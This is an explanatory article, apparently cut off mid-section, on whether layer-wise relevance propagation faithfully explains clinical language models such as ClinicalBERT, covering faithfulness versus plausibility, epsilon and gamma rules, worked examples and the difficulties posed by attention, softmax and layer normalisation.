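# Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation as a Faithful Explanation of Clinical Language Models

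## What it means to explain a clinical language model's decision faithfully

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. It starts from the score behind a decision and works backwards through the network, one layer at a time, dividing the score among the inputs. A clinical language model is a neural network that processes the text or codes in a patient's record. For such a model, LRP gives each word of a note a share of the score, and software can colour the words by their shares. The colouring explains the decision only if the coloured words are the ones the model used.

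*Rationale production to support clinical decision-making* (Taylor, Sha and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A discharge passage describes a man with acute on chronic diastolic heart failure, fluid overload and sepsis, who takes warfarin and has a systolic blood pressure of 160. ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes, predicts that he will be readmitted. The researchers marked the words that mattered most to the prediction, once using the model's attention weights and once using LRP. They found both results fairly intuitive, but the methods they compared marked only some of the same words. The model, passage and prediction were the same each time, so at least one set of highlights omits words that mattered or includes words that didn't.

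### From tokens to a logit

ClinicalBERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Software first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 768 numbers for each one, called its embedding. *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019) adds two more vectors to each embedding, one for the token's position and one for the stretch of text it belongs to. It also puts an extra token in front of the text, used only to collect information for the final classification. The model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time.

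The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

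Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The left-hand formula is the softmax function, which converts any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one score lowers every other weight. A word can therefore affect the result through its value, which is the content it passes on, and through its key and query, which help set how much of each word's content is passed on. ClinicalBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it does this computation 144 times for every passage.

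A feed-forward block follows attention and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The attention and feed-forward blocks each add their output to the vector they received, through a residual connection. The layer also normalises the vectors to keep training stable. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

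*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, normalisation aside, the final score is a sum of terms, one for each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding, because the model combines their outputs by addition. This sum doesn't yet show which words produced the score. By the upper layers, each token's vector already contains information from the rest of the note, so a large contribution from a head in layer 10 could have come from almost anywhere in the text.

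The model's final layer is a classifier that takes the vector $h$ of the extra token and produces the logit, the model's raw score for readmission. In the simplest case the logit is $z=w\cdot h+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and 4 becomes 98%. Explanations often start from the logit because the probability barely changes near 0% and 100%. For example, raising the logit from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points. Mu and Chen chose the logit for this reason in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026).

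### Three kinds of clinical model

ClinicalBERT is an encoder in which every token can draw on every other token, earlier or later, and its output is a score for the whole passage. Huang and colleagues first trained it on hospital notes to fill in hidden words and recognise consecutive sentences, then fine-tuned it to predict readmission within 30 days. Many patients' notes are far longer than the model's limit of 512 tokens, so the text is split, each piece is scored, and the highest and average probabilities are combined. The patient's final risk therefore does not come from any single run of the network, which makes it harder to say what is being explained.

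Other models work on coded health records instead of prose. BEHRT, a transformer published in 2020, is an early example. In these models, a token is a coded event such as a diagnosis, so an explanation highlights entries in the patient's history. The arithmetic inside the layers is much the same as in models that work on prose.

Generative models produce text. They are trained on *next-token prediction*, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as predicting the token most likely to follow a given sequence. Each token can draw only on those before it, and the model computes a logit for every entry in its vocabulary at every step. A four-token diagnosis therefore has four logits, one for each generated token, and anyone explaining the diagnosis must choose which of them to explain. Hospitals already use generative models to answer questions about charts. *Clinical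 Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) lists Stanford's ChatEHR, Penn Medicine's Chart Hero and Duke's Scout.

### Attribution methods

An attribution is a set of numbers measuring how much each input contributed to one output. LRP produces one kind of attribution. Its main rivals are these:

- Raw attention takes the attention weights themselves as the importance of the words.
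- Gradient times input measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding, and multiplies that sensitivity by the embedding.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two inputs.
- SHAP borrows a formula from game theory. It estimates how much the output changes, on average, when a token joins different subsets of the other tokens.
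- Leave-one-out removes a single token and records the change in the output.

Attention has been the popular method of explanation in healthcare. *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found attention in 11 of them, compared with three each for SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. The ClinicalBERT paper uses attention in a typical way. It shows a head that gave heavy weight to "acute" and "chronic" in a sentence about heart failure and sepsis, almost the same one as in the readmission example above, and notes that "chronic" is intuitively a predictor of readmission. This makes the explanation more believable, but the paper does not test whether the prediction depended on the word. An attention weight records how much one token drew on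 another inside one head, and the model does a good deal more calculation before it produces the logit.

Leave-one-out is the most intuitive of these, but it's an unreliable standard for checking the others because it can miss information that a note repeats. If a note mentions heart failure three times, deleting one mention may not change the score, even if the model relied heavily on the diagnosis.

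### Faithfulness and plausibility

These attributions can be judged by their faithfulness or their plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two qualities, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For ClinicalBERT, that process is only the calculation described above. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

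A clinician can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at the words it highlights. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, someone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. Researchers who ask doctors to underline the important words, then score a method by how well it agrees with them, are measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness. The difference matters most when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a bad prediction should often look strange to a doctor.

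Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simple enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They think it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

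Highlights are also limited because they assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. Clinical prose often violates the independence it requires. In "no evidence of sepsis", the effect of "sepsis" depends on "no", and a separate score for each word can't fully express that dependence.

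#### A faithful explanation can be medically absurd

Mu and Chen studied models that use intensive care discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. They broke ClinicalBERT's internal activations down into thousands of features and measured how far each one pushed the logit up or down. The feature ranked highest for pushing towards a prediction of death, above palliative care, responded to text like "abd: soft, nt, nd". This is shorthand for an abdomen that is soft, not tender and not distended, which is a routine normal finding.

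The attribution seems sound. On 30 notes, Mu and Chen compared their estimates with the effect of removing each feature, and the two rankings correlated at 0.976. This check covers only internal features, so it doesn't validate any word-level highlight, but it is good evidence that the model treated a normal abdomen as a bad sign. Mu and Chen classify that feature as a clinical concept rather than a formatting artifact, so their procedure for suppressing artifacts left it in place.

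One possible reason a normal abdominal finding predicts death is that the phrase identifies a type of note and tells the model little about the abdomen. Much of the text in clinical notes is reused. Cahoon and colleagues cite a study of 23,630 inpatient notes in which only 18% of the text was typed by the note's author, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how wording that reveals a note's origin can mislead a model. The researchers pooled notes from the University of Washington, where 41.1% recorded drug abuse, with notes from a Boston hospital, where 19.8% did. A model trained on such a pool can improve its guesses by recognising which hospital a note came from. An ordinary classifier did worse when the researchers raised the share of positive cases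 coming from Boston.

Suppose a model gives a high drug-abuse score to any note containing the Washington hospital's template heading, and an attribution method puts most of the weight on that heading. The explanation is correct, even though a doctor would find it ridiculous, and it exposes a fault in the model.

#### A plausible explanation can be false

Suppose the readmission model in the opening example had responded to a template phrase elsewhere in the note, but the highlights fell on "heart failure" and "sepsis". Doctors would find the highlights convincing because they match medical knowledge, but the highlights would hide that the model would give a healthier patient the same score if the note used the same template. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction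 of reoffending and mistakes a persuasive explanation for the actual basis for the prediction.

### What "trust" runs together

The common claim that highlighting lets clinicians trust a model raises three separate questions: whether the model used the highlighted words, whether that use is medically sound, and whether showing the words to clinicians improves their decisions.

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which spine surgery patients would go home the day after their operation. Their data covered 1,956 hospital stays, 438 of which ended the next day. SHAP ranked "discharge" and the abbreviation "dc" among the tokens that contributed most to a prediction of discharge. The researchers then masked such words in the training notes, but not in the test notes, and retrained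 the model. The new model missed more of the next-day discharges, but its probabilities were better calibrated, meaning closer to how often discharge actually happened. SHAP values are estimates from a limited number of model runs, so the change in behaviour after retraining is further evidence that the original model had relied on these words.

It is much less clear whether the model *should* have relied on these words. Cho and colleagues regard them as a leak of the answer into the input, but concede that some of this language may be legitimate planning. A surgeon who writes that a patient will probably go home tomorrow has examined the patient, so the opinion is informative, but it is also very nearly the outcome the model is supposed to predict. No attribution method can settle whether the model should use it, because the answer depends on how staff write notes and what the hospital wants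 the prediction for. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the evidence a model supplies from the meaning people attach to it. Here, a high score on "dc" is evidence, while "the patient is fit to leave" and "the model is cheating" are both interpretations of it.

An explanation's effect on users' decisions, which Sun calls utility, is separate from its faithfulness, and only studies of people using the system can measure it. Faithful highlights might not help a surgeon if the model repeats the surgeon's own plan. Unfaithful highlights can also improve decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, accept more of the right answers, and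 perform better, even though the system picked every highlighted token at random.

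## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score among the inputs

If a linear model computes a readmission score as a weighted sum of word counts plus a constant, each word's contribution is its count times its weight. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a 2019 study, presents LRP as a generalisation of this sum to deep networks. In a deep network, a word can affect the score through a huge number of routes, some raising it and others lowering it. LRP makes this manageable by handling one layer at a time, because the arithmetic within a single layer is close to a weighted sum.

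### The procedure

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for image classifiers, so their inputs were pixels. For a text classifier such as ClinicalBERT, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the note and store the activation of every unit, which is the number that the unit produced.
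2. Choose the output to explain, usually the logit for one class, and set its relevance to its value. A logit of 2.3 gives 2.3 units of relevance to share out. Every other output gets zero.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below that fed into it, according to how much each contributed.
4. Add up the shares that each lower unit receives, since it usually feeds several units above it. The sum is that unit's relevance.
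5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the embeddings.
6. Add up the relevances of the 768 numbers in each token's embedding, which gives one relevance per token.
7. Add up the tokens that belong to the same word. If the software had split "warfarin" into two pieces with relevances of 0.3 and 0.5, the word would get 0.8.

Bach and colleagues assigned relevance to individual pixels. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) extended LRP to text in *What is relevant in a text document?* and summed the relevance over each token's embedding dimensions. Summing makes sense because relevance is a share of a fixed total, but it can hide opposing contributions. A token whose dimensions carry +3 and −3 gets 0, the same as a token that had no effect.

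For step 3, let $a_i$ be the activation of a lower unit and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to an upper unit $j$. Its contribution is $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$, and the upper unit adds up these contributions and a learned constant, the bias $b_j$. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$$

A unit then usually applies a non-linear function to $z_j$, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This function has one input and one output, so the relevance passes through it unchanged.

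### Conservation

The requirement that holds the procedure together is conservation, which means that relevance adds up to the same total at every layer:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_t R_t$$

Here $f(x)$ is the logit, the superscript is the layer number, and $R_t$ is the relevance of token $t$. Conservation means that the token relevances sum to the logit, so each can be read as a share of it. If the logit is 2.3 and "sepsis" gets 1.1, LRP attributes nearly half of the score to that word.

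Conservation is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms could satisfy, and they warn that a conserved division is not unique and may not be meaningful. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two trivial examples in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels in an image, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel. Similarly, a program that assigned the whole readmission score to the first word of every note would conserve relevance. LRP's value as an explanation therefore depends on the rule for dividing relevance at each layer.

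### The epsilon and gamma rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 5 and −4.99. They add up to 0.01, so the rule hands out relevances of 500 and −499. The total is still right, but two enormous numbers now travel down the network. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator to prevent this:

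$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two relevances fall to 250 and −249.5. They add up to 0.5, so the stabiliser has absorbed half of the unit's relevance. Normally $z_j$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, so the loss is tiny. Researchers have chosen very different values of $\varepsilon$. Arras and colleagues used 0.01 in 2017, while the early medical application *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used 1 in the classification layer and a different rule in the layers below.

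The gamma rule, which dates from 2019, gives extra weight to positive contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j}+\gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

The symbol $w^+$ stands for the weight if it is positive and for zero otherwise. With $\gamma=0$, the formula is the basic rule without a bias, and as $\gamma$ grows, negative contributions matter less. The formula assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU. Many activations in a transformer are negative, so a version for transformers has to sort contributions by the sign of the whole product $a_i w_{ij}$.

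For language models, most people use the epsilon rule. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, applied it to the linear layers of their language models and used the gamma rule for image transformers, whose explanations were visibly noisier. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, also report that the epsilon rule works well on text. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, are less happy with it as a default, complaining that software packages often offer only the basic and epsilon rules, which the published guidelines don't recommend for every network. Their examples are mostly image classifiers, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

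### A worked example with two inputs

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the rule. It has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2),\quad f=2h_1-h_2$$

For the inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the hidden units are 3 and 1, and the output is 5.

Under the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon$ near zero, the output's contributions of 6 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$ become the relevances of those hidden units. Since $h_1$ received 1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, its relevance of 6 splits into 2 and 4. Since $h_2$ received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, its relevance of −1 splits into −2 and +1. The totals are $2-2=0$ for $x_1$ and $4+1=5$ for $x_2$.

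Gradient times input gives the same answer. The output's slope is 0 with respect to $x_1$ and 2.5 with respect to $x_2$, and multiplying by the inputs gives 0 and 5. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) reports that several groups had shown that the basic rule always equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. The match is not exact in ClinicalBERT, because the model uses a smooth function in place of ReLU and contains attention and normalisation, which need their own rules.

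With $\gamma=1$ at both layers, the gamma rule doubles every positive weight. The contributions to the output become 12 and −1, so the score of 5 splits into about 5.45 for $h_1$ and −0.45 for $h_2$. The relevance of $h_1$ still splits one to two, giving 1.82 and 3.64. The contributions to $h_2$ become 4 and −1, so its −0.45 splits into −0.61 and +0.15. The totals for the two inputs are about 1.21 and 3.79.

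The network outputs 4 when only $x_1$ is set to zero, and 0 when only $x_2$ is set to zero.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon$ near zero | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma=1$ | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma$ very large | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Fall in output when the input is removed | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The epsilon rule gives $x_1$ no relevance, yet removing $x_1$ lowers the score by a fifth. At the actual input, $x_1$ adds 2 to the output through $h_1$ and subtracts 2 through $h_2$, so its effects cancel. For the cancellation to hold when $x_1$ is removed, $h_2$ would have to fall from 1 to −1, but the ReLU stops it at 0. The gamma rule comes closer than the epsilon rule to the effect of removing $x_1$, but is further from the effect of removing $x_2$.

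No choice of $\gamma$ would fix this, because the removal effects add up to 6 and the score is 5, so no rule that conserves relevance can reproduce those effects. Relevances can add up exactly to the score and still poorly predict what would happen if a word were removed. A relevance of zero also doesn't show that the model ignored the word.

### Relevance assigned to biases

The example has no biases, but real networks have thousands. A bias contributes to a unit's value without coming from any input, so some of the relevance has no obvious owner. Bach and colleagues give the amount that reaches the inputs. For a positive $z_j$ under the epsilon rule, it is

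$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(1-\frac{b_j+\varepsilon}{z_j+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to unit $i$. A large bias can take most of the relevance, and a negative bias makes the inputs' total larger than the relevance that came in.

Achtibat and colleagues list three ways to handle the bias's share of the relevance. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, the bias adds 3, and the unit's relevance is 5.

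- If the bias keeps its share, as though it were one more input, the two inputs get 3 and −1.
- If the inputs divide the bias share equally, they get 4.5 and 0.5.
- If the calculation leaves the bias out of the denominator, they get 7.5 and −2.5.

The second input counts against the unit in two of these results and in favour of it in the other. Arras and colleagues divided the bias equally in their 2017 text classifier, which keeps the total exact but credits words with an amount that none of them produced. In a readmission model, the final bias may partly reflect how common readmission was in the training data. Reporting that bias separately seems more honest than spreading it over the patient's note.

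The word relevances in an ordinary network therefore won't add up to the logit, even if the code is right. Arras and colleagues (2025) point out that their sum should equal the logit when every bias is zero, and suggest using this to check an implementation.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive such rules from the Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate a complicated function near a chosen point by a linear one. They choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which the score is zero, and write

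$$f(x)\approx\sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x=\tilde{x}}(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$$

Each term in the sum is the relevance of one input. A good root point resembles the real input with only the evidence removed. Montavon and colleagues imagine a photograph with the building blurred and the trees unchanged. For a clinical note, the root point might be the same note without the findings that suggest readmission.

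Finding such a point for a whole deep network is slow and may be impossible. Bach and colleagues note that the search can also end at an image that looks identical to the original, which explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by making a separate expansion for each unit. It treats the unit's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, divides that relevance among the units in that layer, and then repeats the process one layer down.

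The propagation rule depends on the choice of root point. In the worked example, $h_1=x_1+x_2=3$. The nearest root point is (−0.5, 0.5), which gives each input a relevance of 1.5. Choosing the nearest root point leads to the $w^2$ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. If inputs can't be negative, the only root point is (0, 0), which gives the inputs relevances of 1 and 2. This leads to the $z^+$ rule, which uses only positive contributions. The gamma rule approaches the $z^+$ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

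Montavon and colleagues tested deep Taylor decomposition on a one-layer network that detected a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit. They kept all the biases at zero or below to guarantee a root point. The relevances from deep Taylor decomposition added up to the output, whereas those from a single expansion around the nearest root point left out a large part of it.

Later writers cited this theory as a reason to trust LRP, but Sixt and Landgraf argue that it doesn't justify that trust. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. A first-order Taylor expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. In the worked example, (0, 2) lies in a different region from (1, 2) because $h_2$ has switched off. This is why the epsilon rule's score for $x_1$ doesn't match the effect of removing it.

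Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the procedure reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the root points move with the input, a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. They also computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network. With the gamma rule at $\gamma=1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. An untrained network is not much like a clinical model, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, and deeper networks have many more regions with different gradients where a root point could fall.

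They conclude that there is no principled way to choose a rule, and quote advice from 2019 to inspect the network's layers and ask the user which kind of explanation is most understandable. This advice is worrying for clinical use because following it means choosing a rule for its plausibility. LRP may still pick out the right words, but tests on the model have to show that it does.

### Reading negative relevance

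Positive relevance is evidence for the chosen output, and negative relevance is evidence against it. The sign depends on the whole route through the network. In the worked example, $x_2$ got +1 through $h_2$ even though its weight into $h_2$ is negative, because $x_2$ lowers $h_2$ and $h_2$ lowers the output.

When a model has a single readmission logit, a patient predicted to be at low risk has a negative logit, and the relevances add up to a negative number. The words with negative relevance therefore support the model's prediction, and a display that shows only positive relevance would leave them out. Negative relevance means only that a word lowered this model's score in this note, not that the finding protects the patient.

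Some rules can't show evidence against an output. Under the $z^+$ rule, relevance that starts positive stays positive. Montavon and colleagues wanted this property for detecting objects in images, and they acknowledge that it assumes there is no contradictory evidence. That assumption suits clinical notes badly, because doctors routinely record what they looked for and did not find.

Bach and colleagues divided the relevances in each image by the largest absolute value before colouring them. With this scaling, the strongest word in every note would look equally strong, whether its relevance is 3 or 0.03. They suggest scaling over a whole set of images when the sizes of the relevances matter, and the same would work for notes.

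### Choosing the target

The choice of output in step 2 changes the explanation. Arras and colleagues started from the raw class score in 2017, as most later work does. Some researchers start from the probability instead, which can cause errors that are easy to miss.

Suppose two words contribute −3 and +1 to a logit of −2, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. Starting from the logit, LRP assigns the words those same values. If it instead starts from the probability, 0.12, and passes it back through the sigmoid unchanged, the same proportions give +0.18 and −0.06. The signs have reversed, so the word that lowered the risk appears to have raised it. With a positive logit, the signs stay the same and only the scale changes.

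If a model has several classes, the user must also choose whether to explain the logit of one class or the difference between two logits. For example, in a model that chooses between chemotherapy and hormone therapy, the word "metastasis" might add 3 to the chemotherapy logit and 2.5 to the hormone therapy logit. An explanation of the chemotherapy logit gives the word a relevance of 3, but 2.5 of that is common to both logits and doesn't affect the choice between treatments. An explanation of the difference gives it a relevance of 0.5. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the difference is the better target for explaining why the model favored one treatment over the other.

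To study grammar, Arras and colleagues (2025) explained the difference between their models' scores for "smile" and "smiles" as the next word after "The officers that love the skater". In a readmission model with a single logit, the logit is already the difference between the scores for readmission and no readmission.

### What a single backward pass saves

LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, regardless of the note's length. Leave-one-out needs an extra forward pass for every token, or about 500 for a full ClinicalBERT passage. SHAP typically needs more, and integrated gradients needs a backward pass for each point along its path. LRP's backward pass also assigns a relevance to every internal unit. Achtibat and colleagues point out that getting the same information from perturbation would require repeating the experiment at every layer.

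LRP's speed advantage over leave-one-out would matter to a hospital that wanted to explain every prediction. However, the software needs access to the model's weights and activations, which the vendor of a commercial model may not provide, and each new target needs its own backward pass. More importantly, LRP saves time by running the model only once, on the complete note, so it doesn't observe the model's output without each word, as leave-one-out does.

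### LRP on text and treatment decisions before transformers

Arras and colleagues' 2017 model was a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. It slid small filters along the text and kept only each filter's strongest response in the document. LRP gave all of a filter's relevance to the place where that response occurred. If a post used the same phrase twice, LRP could give all of the relevance to one copy, even though the other would have produced the same response.

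The researchers compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which scores words by the squared gradient. In their terms, sensitivity analysis explains what would make a picture of a car more or less like a car, while LRP explains what makes it a car. They found that LRP identified the relevant words better, but they tested this by deleting words, a method that has its own problems.

In *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2018), Yang, Tresp and colleagues applied LRP to treatment decisions for metastatic breast cancer. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a patient's history one event at a time, on 1,048 patients to predict whether doctors had prescribed hormone therapy or chemotherapy. Tested on another 150 patients, the model was right in 76.2% of cases. A clinician who reviewed 69 of those cases agreed with the actual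 prescription 75.4% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the model.

An LSTM multiplies signals by learned gates that control how much of each signal passes through. Yang and colleagues gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, a choice researchers later faced again with attention weights. They started from the predicted probability of the correctly predicted class. They found the results harder to interpret when the inputs mixed numbers with yes-or-no features, so they converted ages and laboratory values into categories.

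One test of the method used an artificial task in which a network had to detect whether a sequence of handwritten digits contained a zero. LRP located the zeros well, with an area under the curve of 0.987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In one sequence it also gave high relevance to a 6 that looked very much like a 0. These results are reasonable evidence that the code worked on a task where the right answer was known.

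There was no such answer for the patients, so Yang and colleagues judged the results by whether they agreed with clinical knowledge and guidelines, and found that they largely did. Records of metastasis, for example, had a total relevance of 3.657 for chemotherapy and −1.192 for hormone therapy over the test cases. But the features that most often supported chemotherapy included "complete remission" of a metastasis, which ordinarily means that the signs of disease have gone. The researchers read this as a hint of progressing cancer. They may be right, since the cancer had spread at some point, but a reader with enough medical knowledge could probably have found a good reason for the opposite result too.

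## Choosing propagation rules for attention, softmax and normalisation

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the inputs to a weighted sum, and in an ordinary layer the weights are fixed after training. An attention head also computes a weighted sum, but it calculates new weights for every note by comparing queries with keys. Its output therefore depends on both the attention weights and the values, and an LRP rule must divide relevance between them. The gates in the LSTM that predicted breast cancer treatment posed the same problem. In transformers, the standard rules also fail on softmax and layer normalisation.

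### Where the standard rules fail

The epsilon rule doubles the total relevance if a program applies it to an attention head's output twice, once for the values with the attention weights held fixed and once for the attention weights with the values held fixed. The total doubles because each pass distributes the output's full relevance. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this happens for any product of two computed matrices. Every attention head contains two such products, queries times keys and attention weights times values, so the error can grow from layer to layer.

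Softmax is a problem because its output is never zero. If all the query-key comparisons, called attention scores, are zero and there are $N$ tokens, every token still gets an attention weight of $1/N$. A rule that conserves relevance must then assign relevance to scores of zero, and the next step back towards the input divides by those scores. This is the worst case of the instability that cancelling contributions cause. If a score of zero is the sum of 1.5 and −1.5 and has a relevance of 0.06, an $\varepsilon$ of one millionth gives the two terms relevances of about 90,000 and −90,000.

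Layer normalisation has the opposite fault, which is that relevance disappears. The layer divides a vector by its standard deviation, so doubling every entry leaves the result almost unchanged. A linear approximation at the actual input therefore credits the entries with almost nothing and puts the rest into a constant term, which acts as a hidden bias. If the entries have variance $\sigma^2$ and the layer adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ for stability, the hidden bias takes this share of the relevance:

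$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$$

With a variance of 1 and a typical $\varepsilon$ of one millionth, each normalisation would lose more than 99% of the relevance. Ali, Schnake and colleagues showed this loss in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). ClinicalBERT normalises its vectors twice in each of its 12 layers, so practically no relevance would reach the words.

### Early attempts

Ding, Liu and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to attention, in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They used the basic rule for matrix products, which doubles the relevance, and passed relevance unchanged through non-linear functions. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), who also studied translation, linearised softmax and layer normalisation at the actual input and divided the hidden bias equally among the inputs. This recovers the lost relevance, but some of it goes to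 inputs that are zero. They used the $z^+$ rule for matrix products, which also doubles the relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues tested both treatments of softmax on LLaMA 2, a generative model with 7 billion parameters. The model had read a passage about Mount Everest and correctly predicted a digit in the height that a 1922 expedition reached. Under either treatment, positive and negative relevances reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$, and the highlights looked like random noise. With the two later methods, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4. The researchers used the AttnLRP rules for every other layer when testing the two treatments, so the treatment of softmax alone caused the extreme values.

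Achtibat and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they left Voita's rules out of their main experiments after seeing unstable results in preliminary runs. But the division by zero follows from the algebra, so this objection doesn't depend on their experiments.

### Attention maps weighted by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two methods in 2021 that combine attention maps with gradients. Both build on attention rollout, which averages the attention weights over a layer's heads, adds an identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Rollout produces the same map whichever class the user asks about. Chefer and colleagues made the map specific to a class by bringing in the gradient of that class's score. Their later version is

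$$\bar A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A_h\odot A_h\right)^+,\qquad R\leftarrow (I+\bar A)\,R$$

where $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, $H$ is the number of heads, $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. $R$ starts as the identity matrix $I$, and the update runs once for each layer. The earlier version used LRP-style relevances of the attention weights in place of $A_h$. Chefer and colleagues later found that leaving LRP out made the explanations more faithful in layers where one sequence attends to another.

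The resulting scores are not relevances in LRP's sense, because they don't add up to the logit. The identity matrix adds 1 to a token's link with itself at every layer, whatever the token contributed. The method also discards negative values, so no word can count against a prediction, a drawback it shares with the $z^+$ rule. The map combines only the attention matrices and doesn't divide relevance within the feed-forward blocks. A reader who sees "LRP" reported for a BERT model needs to know whether the code used this hybrid, because its scores can rank words but can't be read as shares of the logit.

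### CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues avoided the difficult steps by treating some computed quantities as constants. Their method, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights fixed, which turns the head's output into an ordinary weighted sum of the values. The epsilon rule then applies as usual:

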